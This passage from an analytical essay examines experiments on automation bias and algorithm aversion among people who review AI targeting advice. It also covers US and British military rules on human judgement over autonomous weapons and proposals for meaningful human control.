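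Counterinsurgents have another reason to keep such limits. B. told +972 that the bombing had made Israelis safer in the short term but probably less safe in the long run, because bereaved families would make it easier for Hamas to recruit over the next ten years. The collateral damage estimate for a house doesn't account for relatives of the dead who may later join the armed group.

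## Experiments on people who review machine advice

The Israeli military and its former intelligence officers disagree about how carefully people checked the names Lavender flagged, and no reliable record shows which names were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people correct the machine's mistakes and how often its bad advice leads them to a wrong answer.

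Besides automation bias, reviewers may show the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Both failings can lead to deaths. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

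Experiments have found both failures. People seem to resist bad advice fairly well when they can check it against evidence in front of them, but poorly when they can rely only on a doubtful memory.

### A drone operator and a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. They ran the task with 135 university students, then with 423 Americans recruited online. Beforehand, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. The researchers told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so a participant could not protect civilians by never firing.

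In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde (~) meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot gave its assessment, they answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

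The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. It did not actually process them. It disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
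| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with them. Their accuracy fell when it disagreed, because their first answers were usually right and the robot contradicted them at random, so it was usually wrong. This fall applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, the students' accuracy would have dropped from 72 to about 63 per cent.

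The robot also affected people's confidence, which began at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was uninformative. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by eight or nine points. Those who changed their answer had been less confident to begin with (about 50, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs), and they were hardly more confident afterwards, when they had to decide about the missile.

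Giving the robot a physical body made no difference to the students' choices. In the online version, participants changed their minds in 68 or 69 per cent of disagreements with a robot that talked to them throughout, and in 65 per cent of disagreements with one that only displayed text.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. That may be a little harsh, because a participant who thought she was right 55 per cent of the time would expect even a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time to disagree with her in about 46 per cent of rounds. She also couldn't check the robot's answer, since the symbol had gone. She was more like an officer who receives a score without the intelligence behind it than an analyst who can open the file.

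The researchers stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification. As in real target identification, however, participants never learned which of their answers were right.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task in which they could usually check the answer themselves. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

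In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, and the participant could change his answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI program, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than the figure for the drone task, at least partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the adviser disagreed in about half the rounds, participants may have changed their answers in as many as 46 per cent of the disagreements.

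The main finding is that people who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to switch after advice from it. Horowitz and Kahn measured this knowledge on a scale that combined two quiz questions with measures of familiarity and experience. They estimate that people at the bottom of the scale had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent around the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot judge it better.

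The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching also measures reliance rather than error, because some of the advice was right and people who had answered wrongly were then right to switch. The result for people who had done poorly in practice is more useful. As their knowledge of AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

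People who were better at the task itself also switched less often after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched in 18 per cent of rounds, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

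The cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. This is encouraging, because cadets who can see the aircraft usually keep the right answer when AI advice contradicts it.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They had all volunteered, earned a small course bonus for completing the survey, and took it three years after the civilians. They were also far better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the adjustment should account for some of that. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives the idea limited support, since knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice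 after they controlled for the other factors.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials respectively, and concludes that whatever protects people from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. That conclusion may rest on a counting problem. The cadets' figure comes from 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. If so, cadets who were right, received correct advice and kept their answers would count as having rejected it.

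### Israeli military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the experiments closest to the cases in Gaza. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and tested it in two experiments on a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

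His broader complaint is that legal scholars keep assuming that reviewers will rubber-stamp a machine's advice, without testing whether they do. The complaint is fair, and results from 2,015 soldiers are better evidence of how soldiers behave than results from a few hundred students. The result is also hard to reconcile with the account of the officer who said he approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each. The officer may have been unusual, or people may behave differently when they have dozens of names to review and superiors who want more.

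But the finding is about which source people prefer, and a reviewer who distrusts software may still be bad at spotting its mistakes. Suppose he approves 60 per cent of the strikes that human officers recommend and 50 per cent of those that software recommends, but picks which ones to approve without regard to the evidence. He is averse to the algorithm, yet the strikes he approves contain the same share of mistakes as the strikes recommended to him.

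Smaller studies have also found people wary of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The 57 computer science students in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* tended to disagree with advice about cyber threats when the advice came from AI.

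People may be more willing to trust a machine's judgment about what a picture shows than about whether a strike is justified, though none of these experiments tests this directly. If true, this would matter a great deal in counterinsurgency, because an officer might dispute the software's count of civilians next door but never question whether the man inside is a militant.

### What one reviewer does to a list

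In this invented example, a program nominates 100 people, 10 of them wrongly. A reviewer rejects half of the wrong nominations (5) and a tenth of the right ones (9), which leaves 5 wrong and 81 right. The share of wrong nominations falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent (5 ÷ 86).

| | Wrong names left | Right names left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The reviewer described above | 5 | 81 | about 6% |
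| A reviewer who rejects 14 names at random | 8.6 | 77.4 | 10% |

The last two reviewers reject the same number of names, so an army could not distinguish them by rejection rate alone. It would also need to know who the people on the list were.

The assumptions about the hypothetical reviewer may even be slightly optimistic. If the students' initial accuracy in the drone task was the same whether or not the robot's call then differed from theirs, the published figures imply that they rejected about a third of its wrong calls and a tenth of its right ones. The cadets were much better at rejecting wrong advice, but they could see the aircraft.

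Review also has a drawback that a commander will notice. The reviewer in the example clears five harmless people but also nine real militants. The commander may hear about the militants when they attack someone but never hear about the harmless people.

Many errors can also remain after review when software proposes many names. If it proposed 50 people a day, a pace Shereshevsky uses as an illustration, and 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the same reviewer would still miss more than 900 wrong names a year.

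### Remedies

Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments made their own judgement before they saw the machine's, a safeguard many people would recommend. In the drone task, they still reversed about six answers in ten when the robot disagreed, so judging first is not enough. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much judging first helps.

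Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by making people deliberate for a set period before the advice appears or by showing it only on request. They did not test these measures on decisions to kill, but they cite an experiment in which similar ones reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals.

The order in which a machine lists its suggestions can also sway experts. Fingerprint examiners often work from a ranked list of possible matches. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the list, and examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. An army could hide the ranking from the analysts who check suspects, but it would lose the advantage of starting with the most likely suspects.

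Unlimited time to look at the final photograph did not help participants in the drone task, because the photograph no longer contained the answer. In the aircraft experiment, the harder rounds increased switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds could combine less time with more hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

The evidence for explanations is stronger but easy to misread. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of the Israeli study, which says that explanations reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". As Shereshevsky describes the result, more information closed the gap between human and machine sources. This would improve targeting if people became readier to accept good recommendations, but worsen it if they accepted bad ones just as readily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which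 found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review also says that the most effective designs make people verify the advice independently.

Telling people that the adviser was well tested raised the public's rate of switching by less than two percentage points in the nine-country study. The effect was larger among cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other. The trust would have been well calibrated if the description had been true. A contractor's assurance that its software has passed its tests could mislead officers in the same way. None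 of these experiments attached a confidence figure to each recommendation, although a targeting officer would often see one.

None of the experiments added a second reviewer either, but the invented list gives an idea of the likely effect. If a second person had the same habits as the first and judged independently, 2.5 wrong names and about 73 right ones would remain on average, and the share of wrong names would fall to about 3 per cent. But if the first reviewer missed five names because nothing in the files showed that they were wrong, the second would probably miss the same five. He would also reject another eight militants, so the share of wrong names would rise slightly. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if he has different information, such as a source who knows the neighbourhood. He should also not know that a colleague has already approved the name.

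### Language models

Targeting software increasingly gives staff written text as well as scores and bounding boxes. There seems to be no published experiment in which officers review a language model's written case against a suspect. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

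Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) expect, in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, that a military chatbot's ability to converse about any subject will encourage users to treat it as a companion and to ask it for things that nobody has tested it on. An officer might start by having it summarise reports, which it does well, and end by asking it whether a man is a courier. Speech had only a small effect in the drone task, which suggests that a conversational manner alone does not add much trust. But the robot in that task only stated opinions, whereas a language model can also give reasons.

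### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these participants were not tired or afraid. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested an automatic aid for detecting undersea threats with people at different levels of alertness. The aid did not improve detection or classification when people were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. This is worrying for a night shift in a targeting cell because a confident analyst is less likely to ask for help.

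Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful, and no experiment can make volunteers believe that they are about to kill a family or that their friends will die if they wait. Fear and real consequences might make people check more carefully or shoot sooner. The observers in Kabul, who were expecting another attack, made their mistake without any machine advice.

The experiments also leave out rank. In the drone and aircraft tasks, the adviser was a teammate, and participants did not risk a promotion by disagreeing. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's own procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and training individual reviewers would not correct it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on whole teams.

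Reviewers also encounter fewer errors in real work than in an experiment. The robot in the drone task was no more accurate than a coin toss, and an army would be unlikely to keep such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This could happen because reviewers learn to object less when most of their objections are mistaken. If only 10 names in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer in the invented example rejects 5 wrong names and 99 right ones, so about 95 per cent of his objections are mistaken.

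Some errors never reach a reviewer. The aircraft experiment could not measure what people miss when the machine gives no alert, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that the more serious danger is that AI determines which options a commander sees. This is an opinion, not a finding, but it describes a possibility that single-recommendation experiments do not test.

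Surveys of public attitudes measure people's opinion of human control, not how well the humans perform. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for example, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found the least support for fully autonomous lethal force.

Armies could learn more by testing their own reviewers. In a training exercise, staff could slip names they know are wrong into otherwise sound lists and count how many the officers reject. A realistic test would have to be long. If one name in 100 were wrong, the officers would need to review 10,000 names to see 100 wrong ones, and the measured detection rate could still easily be off by ten percentage points.

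## What military rules require of the human: the United States and Britain

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, requires US forces to test, under realistic conditions, how people work with weapons that select targets or help an operator select them. It largely leaves out software used at a headquarters to propose suspects. An officer who approves a name from such software must still obey the law of armed conflict and his rules of engagement, but those apply to the software's score in the same way as to an informant's tip.

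### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public text of a directive first issued in 2012. It defines a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself as autonomous even if a human is "on the loop", meaning that an operator watches the weapon and can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, provided that the operator still selects the targets.

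A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a type of target such as every tank of a certain model. By the same logic, an officer who told a drone to attack anyone with a score above 80 would be using an autonomous weapon, because he would have selected a type of person. If he instead approved 50 names and sent the drone to find those men by their faces, each man would arguably be an individual target whom an operator had selected, although nobody would look at him before the drone attacked. A lawyer could dispute this reading because the directive's own example is a homing missile whose users follow procedures to keep other targets out of its sensor's view, which would be hard to do in a crowded street.

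### Judgement without a loop

The directive is best known for requiring that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a design rule. Engineers must build weapons that allow for this judgement, and the armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise it. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

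The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". A commander might exercise his judgement by choosing an area, a time limit and a kind of target, then activating the weapon. If the weapon cannot finish the attack within the limits he intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official describes the rule differently, claiming that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive cannot require this, because it sets out how to get approval for weapons that need no further human input. The claim may still be true of how US forces have used their weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, told reporters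 at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the word "appropriate" has never been clearly defined. Some vagueness is justified, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and a rule that someone must approve every shot could get them killed. Deciding whether a sleeping man is an insurgent involves no such time pressure, but the same vague word applies to both cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

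Writing "human in the loop" into the directive might not help much. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop the phrase, partly because whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person contributes, and that it tempts policymakers to add a human somewhere and ignore the decisions people made earlier.

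### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before US forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

They must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgement, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the services later substantially change the weapon's algorithms, its targets or the environment it operates in, it needs a new review. For example, a weapon approved for use against tanks would need a new review before it could be used against people.

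Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. No exemption covers a weapon that selects people by itself. In DARPA's example for URSA, a drone set off a flash-bang to stop a pedestrian before any supervisor had heard about him. If such a drone counts as a weapon system, it would therefore probably require senior review under the 2023 text.

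The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still be designed to allow human judgement.

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. This definition fits a missile that veers towards the wrong vehicle better than it fits a mistaken identification. In Kabul, the strike cell hit the white Corolla it intended to hit. Because the team meant to kill a bomber, Zemari Ahmadi's death could also be called unintended. Whether or not it counts as unintended, a review of the missile would not have prevented it, because the missile worked as designed.

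### Software that is not a weapon

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. A program that scores phone records therefore seems to fall outside it, even if many strikes begin with the program's output. This is less clear when the software sends its output directly to a weapon, because the directive covers weapons that identify possible targets and point them out to operators. DiNapoli calls the result a regulatory gap in target development.

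Oddly, this means that a missile with a small target-recognition program must go through the directive's tests, while a program that nominates a thousand people for attack does not have to.

Other Pentagon policies do apply to such software, but they are less demanding. The ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 require its staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they use AI, understand how it works, test it for defined uses and be able to switch it off. A 2021 memo added six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the subject for GAO, the congressional auditor, stressed that the memo was "not a department instruction".

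GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four reported that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

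The office responsible for the policy is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. This affects weapons too, because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in them to be consistent with that plan.

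### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The doctrine revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 seems to contain few detailed instructions on how to check a program's output. It forecasts AI that starts actions while people monitor them, but this forecast is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it does not by itself authorise anyone to work that way today. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the chapter also suggests that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

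The same document warns commanders to "avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This warning is hard to enforce, because an officer who glanced at every name could claim to have provided oversight. The document also says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but supplies none. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use.

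One proposed use of AI is to corroborate targets by comparing several sources. This could have helped at Minab. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The method is riskier with suspected insurgents, because two sources may be wrong for the same reason, as the NSA's score and the US watch list probably were about the journalist Ahmad Zaidan.

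The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. In Maven's workflow, as publicly described, a person selects each target. The official's statement would still be true if the software produced a ranked list that determined which candidates that person saw first.

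### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have been published, so the 2023 text is the latest one available. The Pentagon may have completed an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

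The memorandum gives some idea of where policy is heading. It says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and it does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It uses "controllable" to mean that people can monitor a system and its results and correct it when necessary. A human on the loop could meet that standard. The section on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but does not mention foreigners whom a program wrongly identifies as threats.

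It also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security, along with the associated guidance. That guidance probably included a 2024 White House framework that, DiNapoli reports, forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. The US government has therefore written an explicit rule about keeping a human in the loop, but that rule covered nuclear weapons.

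Opinions differ on how much the update matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried, because he expects the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. That expectation is more reasonable for a missile that might hit its own side than for a list of suspects, because a force can use an unreliable list for months without finding out.

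The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Army followed a day later with plans to field autonomous systems faster, including some to find targets and some to fire on them, according to the National Law Review.

### The Senate's version

Congress could settle some of this by law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". That is stronger than the directive, which requires only that weapons allow for such judgement. The draft would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgement, according to NOTUS. Depending on how the Pentagon reads it, this could cover the decision-support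 systems that the directive leaves out.

The Arms Control Association lists further requirements: operators would need a way to intervene, systems would have to record the data and logic behind their selection of targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. Such records would help in investigating a disputed strike, as the argument over Lavender shows. But the draft does not describe what an officer must do to exercise judgement. It also depends on testing by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

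The provisions on human judgement have committee approval but may not become law. In October the National Law Review reported that a related section, which would create a command for autonomous systems, was only in the Senate's version. By December support for the command looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The provisions on human judgement might still pass even if the command does not.

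### Anthropic and the right to refuse

Anthropic has tried to set its own limits through its terms for supplying Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over these positions, according to NDTV.

The government argues that the state, which answers to voters and courts, should decide how its forces use a lawful tool. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The June memorandum makes this view purchasing policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies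 that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The government is surely right that a supplier should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. A limit agreed in the contract beforehand doesn't pose the same problem, because the commander knows about it and can plan around it. Anthropic's objection is also partly technical. If its engineers think the model will misidentify people, a commander needs to know that, even if he has the legal right to use the model.

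The outcome of their legal dispute may make little difference to how a list of suspected insurgents is used. Anthropic's condition, as Amodei described it, concerns the final decision to use force. If Claude ranked a man as a likely militant and an officer approved a strike on him, the officer would have made that decision, and could meet the condition without examining why the man was on the list.

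### Britain

British policy uses different words for a similar idea. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, published in November 2024, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The Cove also cites the ministry's policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

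The phrases "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate" do not by themselves determine whether a British commander may let software select targets. The first sounds more demanding than anything in the American directive, but oversight can consist of watching a machine that proceeds by itself. The second leaves officials to decide how much involvement each situation needs. NATO's principles, which both countries have accepted, add that "clear human responsibility shall apply", but a person can be responsible for a decision he barely examined.

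Senior British officers have sometimes described the human role more concretely. DiNapoli quotes Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge as saying that, with drones, the person at the end of the chain was expected to make the last assessment. Burridge wanted to keep both "the analyst" and the commander in the loop. That would keep a human involved in identification as well as in the strike, but it was one officer's comment and not a rule.

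The clearest British rule on doubtful identifications is the presumption of civilian status in the first Additional Protocol, which binds Britain as a party. The Pentagon has a similar presumption, but it is in the department's own manual, which the Pentagon can revise.

### A suspect list under the US rules

Suppose an American task force is fighting insurgents in a province. A program scores the phone users there and lists 120 suspected bomb-makers. A major spends four hours on the list, an average of two minutes per name, and approves 110 of them. A week later a commander approves a strike on one of these men, and a drone crew fires a laser-guided missile at him.

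| Step | Main rule | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| The program scores the phones | AI ethical principles and the responsible-AI tenets | Understand, test and monitor the program |
| It nominates 120 people | Targeting doctrine | Avoid over-reliance on its output |
| The major approves a name | Law of war and rules of engagement | Presume that the man is protected unless the information indicates a lawful target, and reach reasonable certainty |
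| The commander approves the strike | Law of war and rules of engagement | Verify the target, take feasible precautions and judge proportionality |
| The crew fires | The same rules, with Directive 3000.09 covering any autonomous functions of the armed drone | Follow the approved plan and stop if the target turns out to be protected |

The major therefore breaks the rules of engagement if he approves a man without reasonable certainty, however long he spent on the decision. But the AI policies do not specify what he should read besides the score, or how precise a program must be before he may rely on it. If only one in ten of the listed people was a bomb-maker, he should have rejected about 108 names, and he rejected ten. Nobody would discover this from the rules he followed, because an approval looks the same whether or not he opened the file.

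The directive adds almost no requirements at the end of the process. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and lists laser-guided ones among its examples. Its provisions on armed drones could apply to some of the aircraft's functions, but not to the major's reasons for believing that the man made bombs.

The task force might later replace the crew with a drone that searched for the man's face and attacked by itself. The directive would then apply to the weapon, and three senior officials might have to review it, unless the Pentagon accepted the argument that the major had already selected the target. The officials would want to know how often the drone confused one face with another, but even a drone that never did so would kill the wrong man if the major had approved the wrong name.

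The directive covers only the use of force with weapons, so it would not apply to a decision to arrest the man, even though that decision might rest on the same score and the same two minutes of review.

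## Where human control must remain: the competing proposals

The American rules let a major approve a name on a list and do not specify what the major must read first. Lawyers, philosophers, humanitarian organisations and governments have proposed clearer requirements, but they disagree about which step needs a person.

The hardest test for their proposals is a suspect known only by his behaviour. Suppose a program that watches drone video flags a man who has walked to the same culvert on three nights in two weeks. Each time he carried a spade, stayed ten minutes and went home. Army patrols use the road above the culvert, and insurgents have buried bombs in similar culverts. Nobody knows his name, no informant has mentioned him, and no camera has shown a weapon. He may be preparing a bomb, or he may be a farmer clearing the water channel for his turn to irrigate, which comes at night.

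### Why a person at all?

People who want human control usually appeal to responsibility, dignity or accuracy.

If a drone attacked a man by itself and he turned out to be a farmer, it could be hard to blame anyone. The engineers did not know he existed, and the commander who launched the drone did not choose him. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. An officer who approves the strike fills the gap in the sense that he can be put on trial. But if his screen showed only a threat score of 87, he would be blamed for a judgement he had no way to make. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to someone who can check it. That person could also be the commander, if she knew before launching the drone how often it was wrong.

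The argument from dignity is that nobody should die because a machine has sorted him into a category. The ICRC (2022) objects that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". The man at the culvert would die because he resembled other men. But an officer could also have decided to kill him for that reason, and humans chose the targets of American signature strikes in much the same way. Dignity therefore seems to require that somebody consider this particular man, and an officer can fail to do that as easily as a drone can.

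The third argument is that machines make more mistakes than people. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that autonomous weapons cannot understand contextual signals as a human does, which makes misidentification very likely. Unlike the other two, this argument would no longer hold if the software improved enough. Nobody yet knows whether software or people would make fewer mistakes at the culvert.

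*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) gives people three roles that roughly match these arguments. A person should be a fail-safe who catches the machine's mistakes, someone others can hold accountable, and a moral agent.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over driverless cars as well as weapons, neither of which requires a person to approve the system's final action. The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

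One way to test tracking is to change only the fact that matters and see whether the output changes. If a farmer and a bomber made identical visits to the culvert, soldiers would have a strong reason to treat them differently, but the program would give them the same score, so it fails to track that reason. An analyst with only the same video would fail too. To tell the two visitors apart, somebody would have to look inside the culvert or ask whoever allocates the water whose turn it was.

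Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent, because the knowledge needed to prevent a mistake may be divided among them. The engineers may know that the program confuses digging with planting a bomb but not that an army is using it in farmland, while the officer may know the farmland but not the program's weakness.

The theory is awkward to apply because people must first agree on the relevant moral reasons. Lavender's list changed when Israeli officers moved the threshold, so in one sense it responded well to what its commanders wanted. A defender of the theory can answer that a wish for more targets is not a moral reason. That seems right, but two armies with different views on acceptable civilian deaths could then both claim to satisfy the tracking condition.

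### A person approves each attack

The simplest proposal is to let software do everything before an attack, but require a person to approve the attack. This is close to what the Pentagon says it does and to what Anthropic asked for.

There are good reasons to require human approval for strikes but not for searches. An army cannot undo a killing, so it makes sense to focus scarce human attention on that decision. The rule is also easy to audit, because an auditor only has to check whether someone approved the strike. And it lets software search far more video than people could watch.

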